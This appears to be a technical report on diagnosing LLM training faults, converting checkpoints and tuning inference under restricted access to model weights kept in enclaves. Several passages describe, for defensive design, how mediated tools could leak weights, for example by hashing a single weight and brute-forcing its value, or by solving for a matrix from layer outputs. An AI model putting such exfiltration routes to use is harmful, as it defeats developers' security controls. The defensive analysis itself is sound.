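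Hardware can be at fault too. In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) studied intermittent faults in models of 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Some faults produced short spikes in the loss, the gradients and the attention scores, which look much like the instabilities above. Others made the weights diverge permanently from the values they would otherwise have reached.

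Few rates of silent data corruption have been published. *When the Hardware Lies* (2026), a blog post on tianpan.co, reports that roughly one device in a thousand silently corrupts data, a figure it attributes to the largest cloud operators. At that rate, a run on 10,000 accelerators would include about ten faulty ones, and the chance of having none would be about 1 in 22,000. The figure is second-hand, and it measures how many devices are faulty, not how often they spoil a training step.

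### What the loss and the gradient norm reveal

The K2 Team's automatic monitor reads only the loss, so operating it requires no access to the weights. Every 30 minutes it checks the last 35 minutes of values. If ten consecutive steps exceed 0.97 and at least one exceeds 1.2, it restarts the run from the last checkpoint before the loss rose. The team set these thresholds for the normal loss of that run, and another run would need different ones. The run went back further than the latest checkpoint 40 times, and 35 of those rollbacks followed a spike.

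The next number to check is the gradient norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared gradients. It measures how hard a batch pushes on the model as a whole. Most developers limit it by gradient clipping:

g ← g × min(1, c / norm)

Gradient clipping with a limit c of 1 shrinks a gradient with a norm of 5 to a fifth of its size and leaves one with a norm of 0.2 unchanged. The K2 Team found that the gradient norm helped predict a spike only in the last ten steps before it, when a rise of one standard deviation nearly doubled the odds. Even that rise may have been part of the spike.

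Marin, an open laboratory, saw clearer signs and still couldn't prevent the spikes. Its 32-billion-parameter model trained for about 70,000 steps with frequent short spikes. The norm of the updates (the changes that Adam makes to the weights) always jumped before the gradient norm did. At step 56,400 the engineers lowered the clipping limit from 1.0 to 0.2, close to the usual norm. At about step 72,200 they also began to clip unusually large updates and skip the worst steps. By step 80,000 the spikes were unavoidable. The engineers could tell from the two norms that the run was in trouble, but not where in the model the problem was.

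### Ten statistics per tensor

To locate a failure, engineers record statistics for each tensor, such as its norm, its largest value, the norms of its gradient and its update, and the number of invalid entries. In an earlier Marin run, which trained an 8-billion-parameter model, the loss began to rise late in the run, when the learning rate was low. The engineers repeated the run with norm tracking switched on, and their log, *916 Tootsie Deeper Spoonbill*, shows the gradient of the last layer exploding. Adding z-loss fixed the problem.

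Statistics like these take up very little space compared with the tensors they describe.

| What leaves after one step | Size | Time at 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| Loss and gradient norm | 8 bytes | Under a millisecond |
| 10 statistics of 4 bytes for each of 1,000 tensors | 40 KB | 0.3 seconds |
| The same for Kimi K2's 69,120 expert tensors | 2.8 MB | 22 seconds |
| One expert tensor at 16 bits | 29 MB | 4 minutes |
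| All weights of a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits | 2 TB | 185 days |

The total size of the log matters too. The largest K2-Horizon run took 450,000 steps, so 40 KB a step would add up to 18 GB. That is 0.9 percent of 2 TB, just under RAND's suggested yearly cap of 1 percent. Statistics for every expert in Kimi K2 would come to 1.2 TB, more than an 8-bit copy of the model. A developer would therefore have to keep the detailed log inside the enclave and export only charts or a sample. If a step took ten seconds, RAND's example limit of 400 KB an hour would allow the 40 KB record for only one step in 36, with no room for other output.

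The choice of statistic also matters, since a summary can hide a fault. Suppose a layer has 64 attention heads, and the largest score is 5,000 in one of them and 10 in each of the others. The average is 88, so an alarm set at 100 would miss the problem if it tracked the average but catch it if it tracked the maximum. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a real failure of this kind. The developers used the normalization from the open model OLMo 3, which rescales the queries and keys of a whole layer together. A few heads grew until they dominated the layer, while the overall scale stayed under control. Normalizing each head separately stopped the growth.

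A fixed threshold can also flag a healthy model. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports attention scores of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished model that works normally. Between 26 and 28 of its heads were above Moonshot's threshold of 100. A more useful test is to compare a model's scores with its own from a few thousand steps earlier.

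Some statistics are hard to obtain even with full access to the model. Modern attention code, such as the widely used FlashAttention, computes the attention scores in small pieces on the chip and never stores the full table. Huang and colleagues point out that reading the largest score requires changing that code or repeating the calculation, which they consider unacceptable in a large run.

Their alternative is to subtract an older copy of the weights from the current one and measure whether the change is concentrated in a few directions. To test it, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model and deliberately reduced the precision of its attention code. In one run, their measure became abnormal about 4,000 steps before the loss began to rise, while the loss and the gradient norm were still improving. The program reads whole tensors from two points in training, far more data than any engineer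 could inspect, and returns a few numbers per layer.

### Replay from a checkpoint

When statistics don't identify the cause, engineers can rerun the same steps from a checkpoint. If the spike doesn't return, a temporary hardware fault becomes more likely. If it returns at the same step, the cause is probably the data or the saved state of the model and optimizer.

For example, the K2 Team resumed ten times from a checkpoint at step 199,500. Six attempts got as far as step 199,538, and five of those spiked within the next few steps. The engineers then went back to step 196,000, and the run passed the same point without trouble. Four later resumes from step 199,500 on the new path also passed it. If the data came in the same order each time, the batch can't have been the whole cause, and the model's state when it reached that batch must have mattered. More spikes followed a few hundred steps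 later, and the monitor resumed more than forty times from step 200,500 before going back to step 200,000 got the run past them.

An engineer did all of this by choosing a step number and reading a loss curve, without needing to look at the weights. The team does not report finding the underlying cause, though it suspects that keeping the learning rate at its peak made spikes persist late in training. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on the team's earlier model, whose learning rate fell throughout, places the vast majority of spikes in the first 40 percent of the run. For the 32-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model, 52 percent of spikes occurred in that part of the run.

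Replay requires many checkpoints. The K2 Team saved one about every 250 steps, kept roughly every twentieth for longer, and copied finished ones to Amazon's cloud storage. The extra copies are harmless for a model that anyone can download, but a developer that guards its weights would have to keep every copy inside the enclave.

### Bisection by machine and by layer

If the evidence points to hardware, engineers have to find the faulty machine among hundreds or thousands. They can give the same calculation to two groups of machines and compare the answers. If the groups disagree, a third group can show which is wrong, and the engineers split that group in half and repeat. With 1,024 machines, ten rounds are enough to isolate the faulty one. Each comparison needs only a 32-byte checksum from each group. Checksums can also locate the error within the model. If a healthy machine and a suspect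 one each return a checksum for every layer's output, the first mismatch shows where the error entered. For 61 layers, that is about 2 KB per machine.

Checksums match only if healthy machines produce identical results down to the last bit, and they often don't, because adding the same numbers in a different order changes the rounding. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) compares machines that a company's monitoring had already flagged as faulty with healthy ones, using a compiler that makes every healthy run identical. Without such a compiler, engineers have to measure the differences and decide how much is normal. Intermittent faults are even harder to detect, because a faulty chip may work correctly during the test.

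A developer can also correct some errors without finding the machine that caused them. Altenbernd and Wiesner's method watches for suspicious updates and recomputes the latest step when it detects one. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that the most persistent damage from errors in the forward pass (the part of a step that produces predictions) came from faults in the query and key calculations. Their system recomputes those calculations, monitors another statistic, and rescales gradients to make them less vulnerable. In models of about a billion parameters or fewer, it increased running time by 1.65 to 6.76 percent. Both methods run on the machines that already hold the weights and send nothing out.

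### When someone has to look at the values

Diagnosing some faults requires particular values. An invalid calculation, such as zero divided by zero, produces a NaN ("not a number"), which spreads to every result that depends on it. The engineer wants to know which tensor had the first NaN, at which step and in which position. A program can return that in a few dozen bytes.

*Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes spikes from which the loss never recovered. The researchers diagnosed them by tracking the largest eigenvalues of the weight matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix can stretch its input. They then changed the position of the normalization layers and lowered β₂. The program that ran the analysis needed full read access to the weights, but the researchers needed only a small set of numbers from it.

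Pictures of tensors are harder to replace. If a faulty chip damages every 64th row of a tensor by a modest amount, the norm barely changes and the largest value may look ordinary, but an engineer looking at a picture of the tensor would spot the stripes immediately. The picture doesn't need every value, though. For one of Kimi K2's expert tensors, splitting the columns into eight blocks and averaging the absolute values in each of the 7,168 rows of each block gives 57,344 numbers, or 229 KB. This is less than one percent of the tensor and fits within an hour's allowance of 400 KB. An engineer who already knew that rows were the problem could manage with far less, but engineers look at pictures when they don't yet know what the problem is.

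### Reproducing the fault in a small model

Engineers can also reproduce a fault in a small model whose weights aren't worth stealing. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, established this approach. It showed that small models fail in the same ways as large ones when trained at higher learning rates, and that QK-Norm and z-loss help both. Before then, outsiders had found it hard to study these instabilities because reproducing them took so much computing power.

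They also predicted a failure. Every model whose largest attention score passed 10,000 had diverged. They plotted that score against model size for each learning rate, fitted a curve, and concluded that a 4.8-billion-parameter model would pass 10,000 at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained it, it diverged. Their study covered slow divergence but not sudden spikes. Chen and colleagues later reproduced both in models of 28 million to 1.4 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, a 404-million-parameter model takes up 0.8 GB, so engineers could read every value in it on an ordinary workstation.

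Small models don't always predict what a larger one will do. Marin's 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter trial run both trained stably without QK-Norm. The engineers later blamed "some hubris" from that experience for leaving it out of the 32-billion-parameter model that failed. In the K2-Horizon family, the 7-billion-parameter model needed about four rollbacks per 100,000 steps, while the 32-billion-parameter one needed at most 1.2.

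### Known faults and new ones

Once researchers understand a fault, a fixed program can detect it and sometimes repair it. *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) describes an alarm that checks for attention collapse in low-precision training and, when triggered, switches on QK-Norm for the rest of the run. The paper also compares repairs started at the same point in training. Limiting the queries and keys rescued both test runs, which ended with losses of about 3.7, while repairs to the softmax left them at 6.45 and 8.07. A developer could certify such a tool once and let it run unsupervised inside the enclave.

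Huang and colleagues' method, like every monitor of this kind, starts from a fault whose mechanism someone already understands. For a new fault, nobody knows what to compute, so an engineer tries something, looks at the result, and decides what to try next. The need to work this way is the best argument for raw access, and Thiergart and colleagues' proposed ban on interactive coding in weight enclaves would prevent engineers from doing so.

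General statistics sometimes expose faults that nobody was looking for. When Wortsman and colleagues compared gradient sizes across models, they found a problem that was not well documented at the time. Typical gradients shrank as models grew, and were approaching ε, the tiny constant in Adam's denominator. Beyond that point, ε would dominate the denominator and the weights would barely move. Lowering ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss of a 4.8-billion-parameter model.

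A developer could also approve in advance a tool that lets an engineer pick any tensor and any two checkpoints, then choose from a list of operations such as histograms, eigenvalues, block averages or the positions of the largest entries. A histogram with 1,000 bins takes 4 KB, so a limit of 400 KB an hour would allow 100 histograms. The tool would have to refuse very small selections, because the average of a single entry is the entry itself. Overlapping selections could also leak single values, as the two salary averages did.

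Marin's rescue of its 32-billion-parameter model is the most detailed public test of what engineers need to diagnose a failing run. After step 80,000, the engineers rebuilt the optimizer's saved state outside the run, using records from the last good checkpoint. That stabilized the gradients for a few thousand steps. They then replaced the optimizer with Muon, but the loss eventually climbed again. Finally, they moved the weights from step 80,000 into a version of the model with QK-Norm and warmed up the learning rate again over 1,000 steps. The loss rose at first, recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and never spiked again. This result is cleaner evidence for QK-Norm than the comparison in the report on OLMo 2, an earlier open model. *QK-Norm*, an explainer on Sebastian Raschka's website, notes that OLMo 2's developers also moved the normalization layers, which makes the two effects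 hard to separate.

Throughout that account, the engineers' evidence consists of loss curves and norms. The repairs required more access than the diagnosis because custom programs had to rewrite the checkpoint. A trillion-parameter model's checkpoint would take up terabytes, but it could stay in the enclave, and the engineers would only need to see the loss curve after the repair. An audited job could rewrite the checkpoint if reviewers were on call, as the training engineers are. The run might even continue from an older checkpoint in the meantime, as the K2 Team's did.

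Marin also diagnosed a problem from the loss curves alone. Near step 190,000, the training loss shifted to a new level while the loss on separate test text stayed the same. If the model had been failing, both should have moved. The engineers suspected the data order, found that their shuffling method could produce long stretches of related text, and replaced it. Loss curves can miss problems, though. During one stage of training for the 3.7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model, only regular evaluations caught drops of about 28 and 15 points on two benchmarks. The loss showed no matching spike, and the scores recovered by the next test.

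Marin and the K2 Team release their weights, so they had no reason to avoid reading tensors, yet their published diagnoses rarely depended on it. These records are biased, though. Retrospectives tend to leave out dead ends, including time spent reading tensor values to no effect, and the developers with the most to protect publish the least about their failed runs.

In the rare case that none of the prepared tools can diagnose a fault, a few engineers could work in an isolated room of the kind RAND describes. The room would need accelerators, because some faults appear only while the model is running. A small cluster can repeat a training step from a much larger one, but it splits the work differently, which changes the rounding, so a spike seen in the original run may not recur.

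## Can checkpoints be converted and checked on new chips without handling the files?

Marin's engineers rewrote a checkpoint to rescue a failing run, but checkpoints usually need rewriting because the next job runs on a different set of machines. A trillion-parameter model doesn't fit on one accelerator, so the training software divides the tensors among many, and each machine saves only the pieces it holds. A checkpoint saved from one arrangement usually won't load into another, because the pieces have the wrong shapes. Engineers call the change from one arrangement to another resharding.

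Engineers need to convert checkpoints when a faulty machine drops out of a run, when fine-tuning uses fewer accelerators than the original training, or when a team tests a half-trained model on a few spare machines. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports 34,794 such conversions in six months on ByteDance's AI platform, which trains image and video models as well as language models. More than half were for evaluation, and only 1,870 were to resume pre-training. That is about 190 conversions a day, too many for anyone to review one by one.

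### From four accelerators to eight

Suppose a matrix has eight rows and eight columns, with its 64 entries numbered row by row. Four accelerators hold two rows each and save them to one file each, so the first file contains entries 1 to 16 and the second contains 17 to 32. If eight accelerators are to hold one row each, the conversion just cuts every old file in half. If each of the eight needs one column instead, the first needs entries 1, 9, 17, 25, 33, 41, 49 and 57, and each of the four old files contains two of them.

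A program can find the right entries by comparing rectangles. The first old piece covers rows 1 and 2 of every column, and the first new piece covers every row of column 1, so they overlap in rows 1 and 2 of column 1. Repeating this for every pair of old and new pieces produces a list of what to copy and where, without using the values of the weights.

In a real checkpoint, the program has to divide Adam's two running averages as well as the weights. Some training software also flattens a tensor into one long list and cuts the list in half, even if the cut falls in the middle of a row. A matrix of three rows and two columns then becomes two pieces of three entries each, and neither piece is a rectangular block. ByteDance's system describes each piece as one full row plus a single entry.

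### Two resharding systems

ByteDance's engineers used to write a separate script for each kind of conversion, and the longest ran to 3,193 lines. Each script ran as its own job, which downloaded the checkpoint, rearranged it and uploaded the result. This delayed resuming a training run by 31 minutes on average, and starting an evaluation by about 10 minutes. Each job also left another complete checkpoint in storage that suited only one arrangement. For a developer that guards its weights, the extra copies are a bigger problem than the delay.

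Wan and colleagues replaced the scripts with resharding at load time. Each machine saves its pieces as they are, and a single index file records each piece's name, position in the full tensor, and location on disk. When a new job starts, each accelerator uses the index to fetch only the saved pieces that overlap with its own share, and the job never writes a second checkpoint. In one test, a 70-billion-parameter model saved from 2,400 accelerators loaded onto 4,800 in 62 seconds, compared with 126 seconds using the comparable tool in Megatron, NVIDIA's training software. Restoring the exact position in the training data as well raised the time to 401 seconds, because only some of the machines held that information.

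Microsoft's *Universal Checkpointing* (Lian, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) converts checkpoints through a common format that stores each parameter as three files, one for the 32-bit weights and one for each of Adam's two averages. With ten arrangements, direct conversion would take 90 converters, but a common format needs only 20, ten into it and ten out of it. Engineers choose from a short list of patterns, such as "copied to every machine" or "cut along one dimension", to describe how the software divided each tensor. The program then joins the pieces and removes any padding. Conversion and loading together took 1.14 to 1.37 times as long as an ordinary load. The system converts only when the arrangement changes, but each conversion writes out a merged copy of the checkpoint.

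To test accuracy, they trained a small model for 200 steps, converted the checkpoint from step 100, and resumed it under ten other arrangements. They report losses within 0.02 of the original run's, but their table includes gaps of up to 0.08. They attribute the differences to rounding, which is plausible, but a small conversion error could look the same on a loss curve.

### From training to serving

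Moving a model from training to serving can change the names and layout of its tensors as well as how they are divided. *AdNanny* (2026) describes a converter that renames the tensors in DeepSeek's public models, splits them for Megatron on 248 accelerators, and later merges them back. Serving software may also reorder or transpose a matrix, or pack it with another, to suit the way it uses the chip. For example, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM interleaves two of the three matrices in each expert.

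Reinforcement learning makes this conversion routine, because updated weights must keep moving from the machines that train the model to those that generate its practice answers. The prototype in *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes each new version to shared storage, where the serving side merges the pieces and divides them again. *WeightBridge* (Jiang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026), a library from Meta and Harvard, sends the weights directly between the machines. In a test with Kimi K2 (2.05 TB) across 64 machines, the transfer took about twice the network's theoretical minimum time. Nobody handles a file in either system, and the direct transfer also avoids leaving a full copy on disk.

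A serving system can also save time by rearranging the weights only once. *FlashBoot* (2026) stores each accelerator's share in the order its memory requires, so later start-ups only copy bytes. The developer must then protect two complete sets of files, the original and the repacked one.

WeightBridge works out the map between the two formats without reading any weights. It fills a dummy checkpoint with index numbers, loads it with the software's own loading function, and records where each number lands. In the eight-by-eight example, the first accelerator would end up holding 1, 9, 17 and so on. Random weights would work less well because a 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible values. Many entries in a trillion-entry model would be identical, and the program couldn't always tell which had moved. Storing the indices in full would take at least four times as much memory as the model, so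 Jiang and colleagues store only the places where the sequence of numbers breaks. Their method works only if loading leaves every value unchanged, so it can't handle conversions to lower precision.

### Checking the result by its hash

A conversion that changes no values always produces the same result from the same checkpoint and target arrangement, so a program in the weight enclave can verify it with hashes, the short fingerprints described earlier. Because the converted files store the bytes in a different order, the program has to read each converted tensor in its original order, hash it, and compare the result with the hash of the original tensor. Hashes for all of Kimi K2's 69,120 expert tensors would total 2.2 MB at 32 bytes each. The engineer needs only a message that all the hashes match, or the names of the tensors whose hashes don't.

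*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test at Amazon, part of a system that checks training software before teams rely on it. The system loads a model, trains it for one step with the learning rate set to zero, and exports it. Every bit of the exported weights must match the original, because a learning rate of zero changes nothing. Before loading, the system fills memory with NaNs so that any tensor the loader skips stands out.

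A mediated tool could convert and check checkpoints without the engineer handling the files. The engineer would choose a checkpoint and an approved target arrangement, and the tool would write the result inside the enclave and report whether the hashes matched. If the engineer could enter any destination, they could use the tool to copy the weights out of the enclave. If the tool could hash any selection of entries, the engineer could request the hash of a single 16-bit weight and find its value by hashing all 65,536 possibilities. The tool should therefore hash only whole tensors.

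A matching hash shows that the values survived, but not that the model uses them correctly. If a converter transposes a matrix and the checking program transposes it back, the hashes match even though the model computes with the wrong matrix. Wen and colleagues found a transposition error in one framework's support for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The framework transposed one matrix in every expert when loading the model, and shape checks did not catch the error because the matrices were square. Training began at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss then fell, and the run passed Amazon's checks for stable training. Wen and colleagues found the error by reading the conversion code and confirmed it by comparing a training step with a reference.

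### New architectures

*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* distinguishes between redistributing the same tensors and changing the model itself, such as its number of experts or its layer structure. A fixed tool handles redistribution well, but if a new architecture has tensors that the tool has never processed, someone has to extend it. For example, Wan and colleagues describe new attention designs that changed the layout of the query, key and value matrices and so needed new resharding code.

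The new code is often wrong at first. In September and October 2026, Wen and colleagues tested five models, most of them recent, across three training frameworks and found 61 problems. Training continued without an error message in 32 of these, which were therefore silent. Ten of the 61 came from converting checkpoints, and five of those were silent. Another five, all silent, came from resuming a run. In one, the optimizer for GLM-5.3-Flash no longer had the correct step count after a restart. The loss then differed by up to 3.7 percent from that of an uninterrupted run, while repeated uninterrupted runs differed from one another by at most 0.02 percent.

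Some safeguards catch only the simpler mistakes. *Orbax* (2026), a checkpointing library for Google's JAX software, compares a checkpoint's structure with a description of the model before loading it, and raises an error if they don't match, unless the user asks for a partial load. This catches a missing tensor but not a transposed square one. Jiang and colleagues warn that converters based on handwritten look-up tables fail silently when an update changes how the serving software loads a model.

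Engineers can do most of this debugging outside the enclave. They can find misplaced entries by using index numbers in place of the weights, which works on any machine with enough memory, and a small version of the architecture needs very little. Only the finished converter has to run on the real weights. Universal Checkpointing's list of patterns would make the converter easier to approve, because a reviewer would usually check a short description of the new tensors instead of thousands of lines of code. Approval might take the 24 hours that RAND recommends for sensitive code, but new architectures are rare compared with 190 conversions a day, which could all use the version already approved.

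### Why identical models give different answers

When engineers move a model to a new kind of chip, they have to check that it still computes the same thing, which they call parity testing. Anthropic, for example, serves Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Hashing the model's outputs won't work for this check because the order of additions affects the rounding, which is also why checksums often differ between healthy machines.

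Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. Adding from left to right, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 each time and finishes with 1,000. If it adds the three fours first, it gets 12, and then rounds 1,012 to 1,010. Chips keep more digits, but the effect is the same, and a large model adds billions of numbers for every token. Each kind of chip splits those sums among its processing units differently.

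Even chips of the same kind can give different answers to the same question. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces most of the variation to batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. The software divides its sums differently for large and small batches, so a user's answer depends on how busy the server is. The company asked the open model Qwen3-235B the same question 1,000 times, always taking the most probable next token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

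The company then rewrote the main operations so that they always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. This made the server slower. In a test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes work to bring the same approach to the serving software SGLang.

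Consistent arithmetic would make some restricted checks much easier. If an engineer changes the serving code in a way that shouldn't affect the results, the enclave can return a hash of the model's answers before and after the change, and any difference is a fault. Thinking Machines Lab also matched training and serving exactly in a reinforcement learning experiment, and training went smoothly. Without that match or a statistical correction, training collapsed partway through. However, the lab's method doesn't guarantee the same results on different hardware. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the GPUs can alter a model's answers significantly, especially for reasoning models, where a small early difference can change the rest of a long chain of reasoning.

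### Setting a tolerance and tracing a mismatch

Engineers therefore have to decide how much disagreement to accept. Wen and colleagues compare the gradients from one training step with those from a reference, the model's own published code, which they run at 32 bits on ordinary processors. For each part of the model, such as the attention layers, they compute

s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

Here g and g_ref are the gradients from the software under test and from the reference, and ‖ ‖ is the norm. The part fails if s is more than four times the larger of two noise levels. One is the value of s between two runs of the same unmodified program, and the other is its value between the reference at 16 bits and at 32 bits. If the noise levels were 0.002 and 0.01, the limit would be 0.04.

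They checked this limit against three models on three frameworks. Software with no known fault reached at most 3.44 times the noise, and software that failed because of a known fault reached at least 4.35 times. The gap is narrow, and a fault that produced three times the noise would pass. Some architectures also lack a trusted reference. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had none at the versions they tested, so the system neither passed nor failed its layers. A developer's own unreleased architecture would have the same problem until someone wrote a second, independent version to test against.

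Engineers locate a mismatch by comparing the two versions layer by layer, as they can when they suspect a faulty machine, but they check each difference against the tolerance instead of matching checksums. An error in one layer carries forward into later ones, so they can also give each layer the same input its counterpart received in the reference. They then compare the operations inside the faulty layer one by one.

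The comparison should happen inside the enclave. One difference score for each of Kimi K2's 61 layers takes up 244 bytes in total, while the layer outputs behind those scores take up about 1.7 GB for 1,000 tokens at 32 bits. The outputs can also reveal the weights. Much of a layer's work is matrix multiplication, and someone who has the inputs and outputs of one such multiplication for 7,168 sufficiently different tokens can solve simultaneous equations for every entry in the matrix. Thiergart and colleagues' draft does not allow direct connections between enclaves, so a developer with GPUs in one and TPUs in another couldn't easily compare their outputs. The developer could instead run the same reference on CPUs in each enclave and compare each chip with that.

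### Anthropic's three bugs

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is the most detailed public account of a parity fault in a commercial service. It describes problems that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. In the first, the company's software sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the start of August and 16 percent in the worst hour on August 31. The second was a configuration mistake on TPU servers that occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been unlikely, so an answer in English might contain Thai or Chinese characters.

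The third affected how each token was chosen. Claude picks at random from the most probable candidates, which the software must first find, using several chips when it runs on TPUs. Anthropic's code calculated the probabilities at 16 bits, but the compiler, which translates code into the chip's instructions, moved some steps to 32 bits for speed. Values near 0.4 are about 0.002 apart in the 16-bit format, which therefore stores 0.4000 and 0.4005 as the same number, while the 32-bit format keeps them distinct. Steps at different precisions could therefore identify different tokens as the most probable, and sometimes the most probable token was dropped from the candidates.

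Anthropic noticed missing tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers fixed the mismatch in precision and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another fault. A fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. On TPUs, the fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one and did more of the calculation in 32-bit precision.

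Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the investigation because they limit when engineers can read users' conversations, so the engineers often couldn't examine the failing requests. Anthropic also blames its evaluations, which missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The postmortem doesn't mention access to weights as an obstacle, and none of the three faults was in the weights. Anthropic didn't propose relaxing its privacy rules. It promised more sensitive evaluations, run continuously on the live service, and better tools for investigating complaints without exposing conversations. A developer that restricts access to weights will need equivalent tools for investigating faults without exposing the weights, and should build them before an incident.

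The faulty method takes a list of scores as input, so an engineer can reproduce the error without any weights. Anthropic sent a short program that reproduced it to the compiler engineers who had developed the method. Sending them a reproduction would have been much harder if the fault had appeared only when the full model was running.

### What stand-in weights can test

Wen and colleagues ran their tests on real weights, which was easy because the models were public. Many of the faults they found would also have appeared with random numbers in place of the weights. The first four examples in the table come from their tests and the last from Anthropic.

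| Fault | Would stand-in weights expose it? |
|---|---|
| Two frameworks left a table of weights out of their exports of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Yes, from the tensor names alone |
| The same model ran out of memory on long texts, because one component's memory use grew with the square of the length | Yes, from the shapes alone |
| Some of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's attention weights received eight times the correct gradient when the software split the work eight ways | Yes, by comparison with a reference |
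| 16-bit training left 92 percent of sampled weights unchanged when they should have moved | Only if the stand-ins are about as large as the real weights |
| The most probable token vanished on TPUs | Only if the top scores are close enough together |

The fourth fault depends on how large the weights are. The learning rate was 0.000005, so a typical Adam update is about that size. In the 16-bit format, a weight of 0.01 can change only in steps of about 0.00006, so the update is lost to rounding. The same update can change a weight of 0.001, where the steps are about 0.000008. Stand-in weights that were all too small would therefore hide the fault. Engineers could avoid this by generating random numbers with the same average and spread as each real tensor, which requires only two numbers per tensor from the enclave.

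Random weights that match a trained model's average and spread are still unlikely to produce the extreme attention scores that some healthy models have, so a chip that mishandles very large scores could pass the test. Random weights also can't show whether the converted model's predictions are still good. A model that spreads its guesses evenly over a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens has a loss of about 12.2 whether or not its matrices are transposed by mistake, so a loss check like the one that revealed the error in gpt-oss-20b, with a loss of 17.08, works only on a trained model. A small trained model of the same architecture can catch much of what random weights miss, and engineers can run it anywhere if it isn't worth stealing. But Anthropic's token fault appeared only in certain model configurations, so the last round of tests has to use the full model. Those tests can run as audited jobs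 that return benchmark scores and one difference score per layer.

Engineers may want to ask for a few real layers to test on their own machines. Wen and colleagues kept their tests small by using only the first layers of each model. The experts in a single layer of Kimi K2 contain about 17 billion weights, or 34 GB at 16 bits, which would take about three days to send at 1 megabit per second. If several teams each received a different layer for testing, together they could hold a large share of the model outside the enclave.

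## Can inference code be made faster without the real weights?

Measuring how fast a chip gives answers mostly doesn't require the trained model, but checking that the answers are right eventually does. Speed matters because faster code lets the same hardware serve more people. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes raising a DeepSeek model's output by up to five times on the same 96 GPUs, mainly by reorganising how the chips shared the work.

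### What serving engineers tune

Much of the work goes into kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on the accelerator, such as multiplying two matrices. The programmer decides how to cut the matrices into blocks that fit the chip's fast memory and in what order to fetch them.

Engineers also tune the attention cache, which stores earlier tokens' vectors so the server doesn't have to recompute them. If the cache takes 10 KB per token in each of 61 layers, a 2,000-token conversation fills 1.2 GB, so the server needs a rule for what to keep. Engineers also choose which requests to batch together and tune the code that moves partial results between chips, since chips can sit idle waiting for one another.

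A few kernels account for most of the GPU time. In *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues recorded which kernels ran in Alibaba's live services on more than 10,000 accelerators, along with their shapes and running times. They reduced 1,303 profiles to 30 operations and 440 shapes. Five of the operations took about 64 percent of the GPU time, and one form of attention alone took 36 percent.

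### Why random weights give the right speed

A chip that multiplies two dense matrices performs every multiplication, whatever the numbers are. Yang and colleagues calculate the shortest possible time for each operation with a standard formula, the roofline:

T = max(F / P, M / β)

F is the number of arithmetic operations, P is the chip's peak rate for them, M is the number of bytes to move, and β is the memory bandwidth. The values of the weights don't appear anywhere.

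On a hypothetical chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations and moves 4 TB of data per second, applying one of Kimi K2's expert matrices (7,168 by 2,048 numbers at 16 bits) to 1,000 tokens takes 29 billion operations, or 29 microseconds. Moving the data takes 12 microseconds, so arithmetic sets the limit. For a single token, the arithmetic takes 0.03 microseconds but fetching the matrix still takes 7, so data movement sets the limit. The two cases need different kernels, and an engineer can tune both with a random matrix of the same size.

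vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, has a setting for this. vLLM's *Engine Arguments* lists a "dummy" load format that fills the model with random values, mainly for profiling, which means measuring where the time goes. The code in vLLM's *dummy loader* downloads nothing. According to vLLM's *weight utils*, the values lie between −0.001 and 0.001, a range that works well for most models. The values must be random for accurate timing and must not produce NaNs. vLLM doesn't explain the need for randomness, but a likely reason is that chips use less power on zeros and may then run faster than they would on a real model.

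The engineer then picks a prompt length, an answer length and a batch size. vLLM's latency test defaults to a 32-token prompt, a 128-token answer and a batch of eight requests, and times 30 runs after ten warm-up runs. For this, the engineer needs only a configuration file from the weight enclave, with the model's layers and sizes. Since 60 of Kimi K2's 61 layers have the same shapes, an engineer can time one or two of them and multiply to estimate the time for all 60.

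vLLM's random weights are less suitable for checking correctness. With a fixed seed, the values depend only on a tensor's size and number format, so tensors of the same size come out identical. A kernel that mixed up two experts would still produce the right answer.

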